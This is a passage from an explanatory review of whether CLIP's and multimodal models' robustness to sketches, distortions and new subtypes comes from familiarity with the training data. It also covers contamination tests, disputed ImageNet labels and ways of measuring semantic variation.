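A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Each test image then gets a score for its closest match in a training set:

nearest-neighbour similarity of *t* = the highest s(*t*, *x*) over all training images *x*

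This score predicted CLIP's accuracy well. CLIP correctly labelled about 35% of the test sketches whose closest match in the training data had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% of those with a near-copy. But LAION-400M contained near-copies of only 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-copies of 0.04%. Even if CLIP got all of those images right only because of the copies, removing the copies would lower its accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

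Close matches that are not copies might matter more. But the correlation could also arise because some subjects are both easy to recognise and common on the web. To find out, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the close matches and trained CLIP again from the beginning. Their rule used ImageNet as the standard of what counts as close:

remove *x* if, for any test image *t*, s(*t*, *x*) > the nearest-neighbour similarity of *t* to ImageNet

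Suppose the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch of a terrier has a similarity of 0.6 to it. A LAION sketch of another terrier, at 0.8, is removed. A LAION sketch of a cat, at 0.5, stays unless it is too close to some other test image. The researchers also added ImageNet's training photographs to LAION, so after the pruning each test image was exactly as close to CLIP's training data as to ImageNet.

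| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION plus ImageNet | None | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned against six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Pruning the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only 5.4 points. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. The pruned CLIP scored about 30 points more than that, a gap known as effective robustness, although its training data were no closer to the sketches than ImageNet is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches between training and test images could not be the main explanation for CLIP's performance,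 and that CLIP had learned more general features from its large and varied data.

### Removing the whole style

The pruning left the cat sketch in place, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged at the time. They had not tried to remove every drawing, because that would need a program that could reliably recognise drawings, and it was unclear what should count as a drawing.

A year later, an overlapping team built such a program for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 images from existing test sets. They counted an image as natural if it kept fine texture, as photographs and realistic computer graphics do, and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They put mixtures and unclear cases in a third group. They then trained classifiers on these labels and set strict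 thresholds, so that about 98% of the images accepted into each group belonged there.

At these thresholds, 57 million of the 200 million LAION images passed as natural and 16 million as renditions. The rest were too uncertain to use. The same classifiers showed that several test sets contained both kinds of image. ImageNet-R, for example, included some natural images, so the team also made cleaned versions of the test sets.

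They trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on the cleaned sets. The scores below are averages over five test sets of photographs and seven of renditions.

| Training data (57 million images) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

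When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on them fell by more than half, while its accuracy on photographs rose slightly. Training set size can't explain the drop, because all three sets were the same size. Putting renditions back restored the score (last row), so the filter probably hadn't removed anything else that CLIP needed.

The CLIP trained on natural images scored 22.0% on renditions in the original test sets, so stray photographs had somewhat inflated its score. Even 17.8% may slightly overstate what a model can learn from photographs alone, because a 2% error rate would leave about a million misfiled images among the 57 million.

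CLIP still learns something about drawings from photographs, since a score of 17.8% is far above guessing on tests with hundreds of classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that a CLIP model trained on more photographs needed fewer added renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, but that adding renditions raised this accuracy much more efficiently than adding photographs. The loss was about as large with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is little reason to expect more photographs to close the gap.

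### How the second study changes the first

The 2024 team ran their classifiers on the most heavily pruned dataset from 2023 and found that at least 6.4% of it, more than 11 million images, was still renditions. The share before pruning was only slightly higher, at 7.9%. The CLIP model trained on this dataset hadn't seen the drawings most similar to the test items, but it could still learn what drawings look like from the many that remained.

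The earlier measurements still hold, but the explanation for the pruned CLIP's lead of about 30 points over networks trained on ImageNet has changed. In 2023 the lead looked like evidence that CLIP could generalise to a new style. Since the 2024 study, a better explanation for much of the lead is that the style was not new to CLIP.

The 44.8% and 17.8% are not directly comparable, because the first comes from one test set and a model trained on more than 190 million images, while the second is an average over seven test sets for a model trained on 57 million. Only rows within the same table can be compared fairly. Both studies also varied style rather than subtype, so they don't show how much of CLIP's high scores on the BREEDS tasks is due to familiarity with the subtypes.

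### Sketches of some classes but not others

The pruned CLIP may have learned about drawings from sketches of cats and about dogs from photographs, then combined the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. Researchers call this compositional generalisation. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2025) tested it by controlling which classes appeared in which styles in CLIP's training data.

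The researchers started with captioned photographs of every class and added images in DomainNet's other styles, such as sketches and clip art. For each style, they divided the classes into one group that could appear in training in that style and another reserved for testing. All models were tested on the same sketches of the second group, but any DomainNet class was allowed as an answer.

| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
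|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of the first group | 19.2% |
| Photographs and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of the first group | 28.1% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches of both groups | 44.3% |

The last row is an upper bound, since that model had trained on other sketches of the classes in the test. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles to the training data raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%, a little under half of the way to the upper bound. So CLIP can generalise to an unfamiliar style to some extent if its training data include several others.

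Adding sketches of the first group of classes made the model slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learned a shortcut. If the only sketches in training show cats and cars, the model can learn that any sketch is probably a cat or a car, which is true in training but leads to errors on sketches of dogs.

To test this explanation, they replaced those sketches with drawings from ImageNet-Sketch of classes that DomainNet lacks. Accuracy rose to 36.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between the photographs-only result and the upper bound. The model may still have linked sketches with the classes it had met as sketches, but those classes were no longer among the possible answers, so the link could cause fewer errors. The model could apparently combine a familiar style with a familiar class all along, but the list of possible answers had hidden part of this ability.

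Quick doodles were an exception. CLIP correctly labelled 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles were in its training data, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes, even though it had trained on every other style. Kempf and colleagues compared the network's internal activity across styles and found that it shared fewer units between doodles and the other styles. If CLIP processes doodles separately, learning about dogs from photographs and paintings would do little to help it recognise a doodle of a dog. The evidence is consistent with this explanation, but it is correlational.

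Kempf and colleagues argue that compositional generalisation could be the main reason the 2023 pruning did so little damage. The parallel with their experiments is plausible but inexact. The pruning rule depended on similarity rather than class, so a dog sketch that looked unlike every dog in the test set could have stayed in the training data. Their experiments were also much smaller, with base datasets of about 0.5 to 10 million images.

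Test designers should record which combinations of class and style the training data contain, because "trained on sketches" could describe both the model that scored 19.2% and the one that scored 44.3%.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another response is to make test images of a kind that the web hardly contains. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) applies six artificial distortions, designed for this purpose, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs. With 273 photographs per class and five strengths of each distortion, the set has over 130,000 images.

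They give three kinds of evidence that the distortions are newer to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C, an older set that uses effects such as blur and noise:

- By searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's effects, they easily found similar pictures.
- Models did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes.
- The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's embedding, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

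The lower accuracy is weak evidence, since a distortion can be hard simply because it destroys information. The distance is better evidence, but it compares whole collections, so it can't rule out a few similar pictures in LAION.

Li and colleagues tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person viewed an image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. For each distortion, the table gives the highest accuracy among the people and among the models in the published results, with each accuracy averaged over the five strengths.

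| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image and its colours sideways | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short coloured lines | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of squares in a checkerboard pattern | 63.4% | 98.6% |
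| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, stars and squares | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with patches of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Averaged over all six distortions, the best single model scored 67.5%, while the average person scored 47.0% and the best human scores averaged 55.2%. Each person worked on only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% combines scores from different people, which if anything favours humans in the comparison. In similar experiments a few years earlier, people had done far better than models.

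The advantage is largest when something covers the object, but it is less impressive there for two reasons. The stickers hide about 66% of the object at the weakest setting and 92% at the strongest, so a model that still answers correctly may be using the background. Some of the best models were also trained by filling in hidden parts of images, which Li and colleagues suggest may have prepared them for covered objects. If so, part of the test was already familiar to them.

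Models and people also made different mistakes. Error consistency between them was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, about the same as for older models, so models had become more accurate without making more human-like errors.

Li and colleagues checked that the images were not impossible to classify by training one model further on ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. The images therefore still contained enough information for a model to do much better, though that information was not necessarily about the object.

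Like other corruption tests, LAION-C leaves the object itself unchanged, so it does not test semantic variation. The result does show that web-trained models can handle some images unlike those in their training data, so familiarity does not explain all of their success. The drawback of guaranteeing novelty is that a style missing from the web may be one that few users will ever need a classifier to recognise, since styles that people often use will be on the web.

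### Multimodal models

Many people now classify pictures with multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. These models answer in words, so a tester has to decide how to turn each answer into a label. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three ways of doing this on ImageNet. They gave the model four options, gave it all 1,000 class names, or let it name the object freely and then used a text embedding to find the closest class name.

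The choice of answer format can affect accuracy more than a change of image style. The model LLaVA-OneVision scored 43.4% when it had to reproduce a name from the full list exactly, and 62.0% when it answered freely. Offering four options inflated scores, especially when the wrong answers were chosen at random. Replacing these with classes that another network often confused with the right one lowered accuracy by 10–15%. A tester who uses four options for photographs and free answers for sketches could therefore see a drop in accuracy caused by the change in answer format, not by the sketches.

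Label quality also affects the results. Kisel and colleagues relabelled 31,250 ImageNet test images from 625 classes, allowing several labels per image. With the new labels, the accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, while EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%. On the 1,894 images with a single new label that contradicted the old one, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 scored 26.8%. EVA-02 had probably learned some patterns in ImageNet's labelling that helped it on the original test.

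For a multimodal model, it can also be unclear what counts as being in the training data. Developers often build one by joining a vision model to a language model and training the combination on pictures with matching text. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that when this last stage left out certain concepts, such as zebras, the combined models failed to recognise them in every case. This happened even though each half could already have learned about zebras, the vision model from pictures alone. The test withholds whole classes, so it is closer to zero-shot learning than to a test of new subtypes. But it shows that having pictures of zebras in the training data may not be enough if training never connected them to the word.

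*Generalize LMMs to Versatile Visual Modalities via Fabricated Modality Synthesis* (2026) is more encouraging about unfamiliar kinds of image. It describes training multimodal models on artificial kinds of image and then testing them on real kinds absent from that training. Performance rose by 8.2% on perception tasks and 3.8% on understanding tasks. Variety in training seems to help with styles that the training leaves out, as with the extra styles that Kempf and colleagues added.

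*OODBench*, by Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), tests whether multimodal models detect likely unfamiliar objects in everyday and street photographs. Its designers had no access to most models' training data, so they used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each photograph matched the name of an object in it. They selected an object if its score was low or if another name scored higher. The hardest group contains the objects that met this criterion with both models.

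The set has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a given object, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 92.0% on ordinary objects and 65.1% on the hardest group. The other nine models also did much worse on the hardest group. Most of them date from around 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do by late 2026.

Part of the drop is built into the test, as with ImageNet-A, because CLIP and BLIP-2 had already done poorly on these objects. Lin and colleagues also include objects that are inconspicuous or unrelated to the main scene. A small traffic light behind a bus may be hard to spot however many traffic lights the model trained on. Only their other category, objects in an unusual form, is semantic variation. When a model's training data is secret, they treat the drop as evidence that the objects are unfamiliar to the model, but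 objects that are hard for everyone would produce the same drop.

### When the training data are secret

A tester who can only send questions to a company's model cannot use pruning or retraining. The simplest alternative is to use test items made after the model's training ended. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes this approach with new competition problems. The survey also reports that training on altered versions of test items can raise scores almost as much as training on exact copies, so the new items need to differ in substance. For images, a tester could take new photographs or commission new drawings. This prevents sample contamination but not domain contamination, since a model tested on a new pencil sketch may have trained on other pencil sketches.

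New labels for old images offer weaker protection, because models may already have trained on the images. Kisel and colleagues had not yet released their labels when they published their results, so no model could have trained on them, but the ImageNet images had been available for more than a decade.

A tester can also alter existing items and check whether the model's answers change accordingly. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, did this with multiple-choice questions about pictures. For each question, they picked a different answer at random and used an image generator to change the picture to match, for example by changing the number on a speed-limit sign. They then removed altered questions without a clear answer, which left 478 of the 1,500 questions in the MMStar test.

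To see whether the method works, they deliberately trained two open models on the test questions and compared them with the untouched versions.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, untouched | 37.8% | 69.3% |
| The same, after one round of training on the test | 52.5% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untouched | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| The same, after three rounds of training on the test | 99.0% | 56.0% |

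Both uncontaminated models did better on the altered questions, and both contaminated ones did worse. Park and colleagues therefore treat any drop as a sign of contamination, which requires no clean model for comparison. But the altered questions are clearly easier, so a lightly contaminated model might still improve on them and go undetected. The method also detects only sample contamination. A model that had trained on thousands of other speed-limit signs would pass, as it should, because the question is meant to test whether a model can read a new sign correctly.

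Other detectors measure a model's confidence. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, add examples from a dataset to a language model's prompt. The examples usually make the model more confident about other items from a dataset it has not seen, but can make it less confident if the dataset was in its training data. However, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers, can hide contamination from detectors. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on the test data.

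More is possible if the developer releases the model but not its data. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, use the model's own embeddings to sort the test items. Before any further training, they measure how well each image matches its correct label:

alignment = the cosine similarity of the image's embedding and the label's embedding

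They then fine-tuned CLIP on some styles and tested it on another. Alignment before fine-tuning predicted accuracy afterwards much better than the test image's similarity to its closest match in LAION did. Accuracy was close to 100% on the best-aligned images and close to zero on the worst-aligned. Methods designed to help with new styles did well on the best-aligned images, but all did poorly on the worst-aligned.

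Teterwak and colleagues call the two groups "in-pretraining" and "out-of-pretraining", but the split doesn't identify what was in the pretraining data. An image may match its label poorly because its style is new, the label is wrong or the picture is unclear. The split is still useful for testing whether fine-tuning has taught CLIP anything it did not already know.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to make CLIP unlearn a set of styles, as a substitute for retraining without them that takes less compute. They trained it until a small classifier could no longer distinguish its embeddings of DomainNet images from random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned pictures to preserve its other abilities. Accuracy fell from 57.9% to 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and from 12.1% to 0.3% on its doodles.

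The forgetting was incomplete and extended beyond style. Accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and training on the ordinary pictures alone accounted for less than half of that loss. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 32.3% to 30.7%. The model had apparently forgotten something specific to DomainNet's sketches but still recognised other sketches about as well as before. If so, the procedure is a poor substitute for removing every sketch from the training data, which the 2024 study tried to do.

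## Which variations within a class are meaningful?

Removing every sketch from a model's training data requires deciding what counts as a sketch. Building BREEDS required a similar decision about whether a parking meter counts as a timepiece. Choices like these determine which changes a classifier should ignore. The simplest rule is that a classifier should ignore a change if the oracle gives the same label before and after it.

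### The oracle definition

Lin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DC4L*, state this rule formally. Write o(*x*) for the oracle's label for an input *x*, and T for a change, such as blurring. T preserves the class if, for every input *x*:

o(T(*x*)) = o(*x*)

Which variations are meaningful depends on the classes. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a mirrored letter b becomes a d. Replacing a poodle with a Dalmatian keeps the label "dog" but not the label "poodle". As with the rewrites of text, a tester has to know the task before listing the changes that keep the label.

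Many changes that meet the definition are trivial. Lin and colleagues include adding random noise, and changing a single pixel would usually qualify too. A classifier could be unaffected by thousands of such changes and still misclassify Dalmatians. The definition therefore sets a minimum condition for a fair test item, but it doesn't identify the variations worth testing.

It also assumes that the oracle has one answer for each item. When the oracle is a panel of people, this is often false.

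### Disputed labels

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers normally use for testing. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

Earlier teams' estimates of the share of images with several valid labels ranged from 11.0% to 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original instruction to label every visible object. They later dropped this rule because annotators were zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognise only from context, so the labels had come to depend on how hard each person looked.

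The labels people accept also depend on how they are asked. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that people often accepted several labels for one object when they judged each label separately, but were much less confused when they had to choose between the labels side by side. Some of the confusion came from classes with similar meanings, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a few pairs of classes whose images are essentially indistinguishable.

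Leaving out disputed images makes the remaining labels more reliable but, like a strict selection threshold, may also remove unusual instances. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that one earlier relabelling left about 6% of the images without a label because the annotators could not agree.

Even a unanimous panel can be wrong. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, an American snake that non-experts can hardly distinguish from the viper, so adding more untrained voters would not have helped. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

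Other disputes are about the class itself. The annotators kept asking whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Volkov and colleagues gave an object that imitates a member of a class that class's label, plus a mark showing that it is a toy, a drawing or another kind of rendition. They had expected to settle the guidelines in advance, but new cases kept forcing them to revise class names and definitions during the work. They then began a second pass over the images. In a smaller relabelling, Kisel and colleagues also had annotators refine the definitions in a group chat as they worked.

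### Typicality and family resemblance

Some of these disputes may come from how categories work rather than from careless annotators. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature common to them all. Board games share some features with card games, which share others with ball games. He called this family resemblance, after the overlapping likenesses between members of a family.

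In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis found in *Family Resemblances* (1975) that the most typical members tend to share the most features with other members.

If Wittgenstein was right, a class such as "game" or "furniture" may have no defining feature for a classifier to learn. A short written definition will then probably exclude some items that people would include. A classifier could be right to rely on several overlapping features, so long as those features belong to the objects and not to their backgrounds.

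Typicality is also different from membership. A penguin is an atypical bird, but nobody who knows about birds doubts that it is one. Many people would doubt that a parking meter, an atypical timepiece, is a timepiece at all. The best items for testing semantic variation are like the penguin: atypical, but with a label people agree on.

The selection frequencies used for ImageNetV2 reflect both whether an image belongs to a class and how typical it is. To separate the two, a tester could ask one group "Is this a throne?" and another "How typical a throne is it?", then keep the items that the first group largely agrees are thrones but the second rates as atypical.

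### Too much invariance

Contrast sets for text can expose a classifier whose output stays the same when the correct label changes. The same failure occurs outside text. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define it with the same oracle. If D is the classifier, *x* the original input and *x*′ the changed one, the failure occurs when:

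o(*x*′) ≠ o(*x*), but D(*x*′) = D(*x*)

(They use "semantic" for changes that alter the correct label, which is the reverse of its use in "semantic variation" here.)

They illustrate the problem with two spheres that share a centre, where the task is to tell which sphere a point is on. Suppose each point has 100 coordinates, the inner sphere has a radius of 1 and the outer one has a radius of 10. A perfect classifier calculates a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 5.5, halfway between the two radii. A faulty classifier does the same but leaves out the last coordinate.

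Leaving out one coordinate hardly matters for points drawn at random. The squares of an outer point's coordinates add up to 100, so each square is 1 on average. Omitting one typically reduces the calculated distance from 10 to √99, about 9.95, still far above 5.5. Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind can reach perfect accuracy on an ordinary test. Randomly rotating the points about the centre, which never changes their class, would almost never expose the fault either.

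An inner point might have a last coordinate of 0.1 and other coordinates that give a distance of 0.995. Raising the last coordinate to 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere, since √(0.995² + 9.95²) is about 10. The faulty classifier still calculates 0.995 and outputs "inner". If a tester moves every inner point in this way, accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing.

Jacobsen and colleagues found the same kind of failure with pictures. They built an image network that can run backwards, from its internal numbers to a picture. They combined the class scores from one picture with the remaining internal numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to make a new picture. It looked like the second picture, but the network gave it exactly the first picture's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network was about as accurate on ordinary photographs as a standard ResNet-18. The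 new pictures are artificial, so they don't show how often this failure happens in use.

Another of their experiments connects the failure to shortcuts. They added one pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that revealed the digit. Two networks trained on these pictures made no errors on them, but had error rates of 57% and 74% on pictures without the pixel. With the pixel present, the networks could identify the digits without learning much about their shapes. A training method that penalised the network for leaving information about the class unused lowered the error rate from 57% to 35%.

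Changes that keep the class can't expose this failure, so image tests also need some that alter it.

### Measuring how much an instance differs

Novelty comes in degrees, whereas an oracle either gives the same label or doesn't. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues compare novelty to the sorites paradox, in which a heap of sand loses one grain at a time, but no single grain marks the point at which it stops being a heap. They argue that, similarly, no exact point separates familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, and that researchers should measure how far each picture has shifted from the training data.

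They use CLIP, which can produce comparable embeddings for pictures and written descriptions. Descriptions are easy to vary one part at a time, as in "a photo of a dog", "a sketch of a dog" and "a photo of a chair". From such descriptions they learn a matrix W that rearranges an embedding *f*, so that its first half depends mainly on the subject and its second half mainly on the style:

content half = first half of *f*W

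style half = second half of *f*W

They then apply the same matrix to pictures. For a test picture *t*, they calculate:

content shift of *t* = smallest distance from the content half of *t* to that of any training picture

style shift of *t* = smallest distance from the style half of *t* to that of any training picture

The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. In practice, it is measured to the tenth-closest training picture, so that one odd picture can't determine the result.

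Suppose a sketch of a poodle has a content shift of 0.05 and a style shift of 0.40, which means its subject is familiar but its style is not. The two figures can come from different training pictures, so ten sketches of teapots in the training set could be enough to make the style shift small. The style shift therefore responds to domain contamination, which a search for near-copies of the poodle sketch would miss.

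Long and colleagues compared 11.6 million pictures from ImageNet-21K with the smaller ImageNet collection. They divided each of the two shifts into eight levels, which gives 64 groups, one for each combination of levels.

| Content shift | Style shift | Pictures in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | Lowest level | 472,201 |
| Highest level | Lowest level | 898 |
| Lowest level | Highest level | 0 |
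| Highest level | Highest level | 38,703 |

A test of new styles needs pictures of familiar subjects in very unfamiliar styles, but the group that would hold them is empty. Long and colleagues used an image generator to make a second collection with 5,000 pictures in every group.

The two shifts may go together because unusual subjects really do appear in unusual styles, but the measurement may also fail to separate subject from style. Using only the content half of its embedding, CLIP labelled 67.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 70.1% using the full embedding. Using only the style half, it labelled 7.3% correctly, while random guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The style half therefore contains some information about the subject, so a new subject could register partly as a new style.

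Neither shift determines the correct label. A hairless dog might have a larger content shift from a set of dog photographs than a fox does, but only the fox is outside the class.

### When does a gyoza become a samosa?

Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, measure a change in a chosen direction instead. They start with a picture of gyoza, which are Japanese dumplings usually folded into a crescent, and two descriptions: "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". CLIP's embeddings of the descriptions define a flat plane within the embedding space. They split the picture's embedding into a part within this plane and a remainder, and turn only the part within the plane:

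embedding at angle φ = *r*(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + remainder

Here *r* is the length of the embedding's part within the plane, e₁ points towards the plain description, and e₂ is at right angles to e₁, on the side of the triangular description. As φ increases, the embedding moves towards "triangular" while the remainder stays fixed. Yang and colleagues rescale φ to an extent that runs from 0 for the original picture to 1 for the target.

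The difference between CLIP's similarity scores for any two labels has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, so Yang and colleagues can calculate exactly where the label changes. This is called certification because it gives a mathematical guarantee for every extent in a range, including untested ones.

The gyoza's label remained "gyoza" up to an extent of 0.77 and then became "samosa", a South Asian pastry that is often triangular. Making a samosa rounder changed its label to "gyoza". Adding "on a plate" to the description of the gyoza never changed the label.

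The certificate guarantees where CLIP's label changes to "samosa", but whether that change is an error depends on what defines gyoza. If the recipe defines it, a gyoza folded into a triangle is still a gyoza, and CLIP is wrong beyond 0.77. If the class covers whatever people would call gyoza from a photograph, "samosa" may be a reasonable answer. The real photographs whose embeddings were closest to that of the fully triangular gyoza were of samosas.

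A panel can't settle the question directly either, because there is only a list of numbers at 0.77, with no picture to judge. A cook could make gyoza in a series of increasingly triangular shapes and photograph them. The recipe would determine the correct label under one definition, and people's answers to the photographs would determine it under the other.

A different problem is that some classes overlap. In another of their examples, the label changed to "dumplings" at 0.63 with the description "a soft photo of gyoza". A softer photograph shouldn't change the food, but gyoza are dumplings, so both labels are correct. "Rifle" and "assault rifle" overlap in the same way.

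The extents are also hard to compare. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective scale for how big something must be to count as "big". They fix the end of the scale with either a description or a reference picture, so 0.77 for "triangular" and 0.63 for "soft" aren't on a common scale.

### Variation taken from similar items

A tester can avoid naming attributes by looking at how similar items differ from each other. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, take this approach. For each test item, their method has four steps:

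1. Find its 500 nearest neighbours in the training data.
2. Calculate the directions in which these neighbours vary, and how much they vary in each.
3. Make noisy copies of the item, with more noise in the directions where the neighbours vary more.
4. Classify the copies. If a large enough majority get the same label, the method guarantees that label for a region around the item.

The guarantee applies to the majority label over noisy copies, not to the original classifier's answer on a single picture. If *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of copies with that label, and σ is the overall noise level, then along each direction:

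reach of the region = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) × standard deviation of the neighbours

The function Φ⁻¹ is the probit scale used for accuracy lines, and it converts 0.84 to about 1. In the invented animal example, the typical poodle scores 7 for muzzle length and 9 for coat curliness. If its neighbours have a standard deviation of 2 for coat curliness and 0.5 for muzzle length, then with σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.84 the region extends 1 unit in either direction for coat curliness and 0.25 for muzzle length.

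A Dalmatian, with a coat score of 1, is far outside that region. The method describes variation in the training data, so it can't guarantee much about subtypes missing from that data. Niazi and colleagues tested classifiers on faces with an attribute absent from training, such as glasses. Some guarantees remained, but certified accuracy (the share of items whose label is both correct and guaranteed) fell noticeably for several attributes.

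In the main test, a classifier decided whether a face was smiling. At the highest noise level, certified accuracy was 86%, compared with 45% when the noise was equal in all directions. The comparison used 100 faces, and the two methods may not have changed the pictures by the same amount at the same noise level.

Excessive invariance is also a problem for this test. The method chooses neighbours by distance, not label, so the neighbours of a smiling face may include faces that aren't smiling. Niazi and colleagues report that the noise produced altered smiles and open or closed mouths. If some of these changes would lead a person to stop calling the face smiling, the method certifies a mistakenly constant label as robustness. Using only neighbours with the same label would reduce this risk.

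### Can a learned model measure variation?

Most of these measurements depend on an embedding from a trained network, which can have the same weaknesses as the classifier being tested. Long and colleagues measure with CLIP and assume that its training covered all the kinds of picture they measure. If CLIP barely distinguishes two styles, the measured style shift between them will be small even if they look very different to people.

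Yang and colleagues use CLIP both as the classifier and as the source of the direction called "triangular". They compared their calculated changes with sequences of real photographs, but they also used CLIP to order the photographs. Some agreement was therefore likely even if CLIP represents the attribute differently from how people understand it. They also note that a perfect match is weak evidence when the label never changes along the sequence.

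In the smile experiment, Niazi and colleagues compared pixels directly instead of using a learned embedding. This works for portraits that all have the eyes and mouth in about the same place, but in ordinary photographs, moving a dog to the left can change more pixels than replacing it with a cat. They used learned embeddings for their ImageNet and caption experiments.

Estimates of labelling errors have the same weakness. To check ImageNet-Sketch, Volkov and colleagues took the 33,120 drawings on which two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. That answer contradicted the official label for 13.38% of them. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the models' shared answers were wrong 4.74% of the time, judged by the new labels. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives an estimate that 8.64% of the drawings, or about 2,860, are mislabelled.

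Volkov and colleagues call this a lower bound, but that assumes the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on drawings than on photographs. The assumption is doubtful because models were generally less accurate on renditions in Volkov and colleagues' own tests. A person would need to check a sample of the drawings to estimate how many labels are wrong.

A tester can check a measure of variation on known changes. For example, she could photograph 100 toys and have an artist draw each one. The style shift should rise from photograph to drawing while the content shift stays about the same. She could also compare the measured shifts with people's ratings and repeat the measurement with a model trained on different data.

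### Is a tattoo a sketch?

A written rule can settle whether an ambiguous image counts as a photograph or a rendition. ImageNet-R includes tattoos as renditions, although a photograph of a tattooed back is also a photograph of skin, with pores, hair and natural lighting.

To remove renditions from CLIP's training data, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the presence of fine texture to decide whether an image was a rendition. That rule alone doesn't settle how to label tattoos, because skin has fine texture and the drawing on it usually doesn't. Their labelling guide therefore classes a picture of a tattoo as ambiguous if the hand or back is clearly visible. Sculptures surrounded by real objects are also ambiguous.

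The guide's texture rule also differs from everyday language in some cases. A photograph so blurred that it has lost most of its texture belongs with the drawings, and a very realistic painting could pass as natural. A stuffed toy bear could be either, depending on whether its plush counts as fine texture or as simplified fur. Volkov and colleagues would label the toy a rendition in both cases, because their definition depends on whether an object imitates a member of the class.

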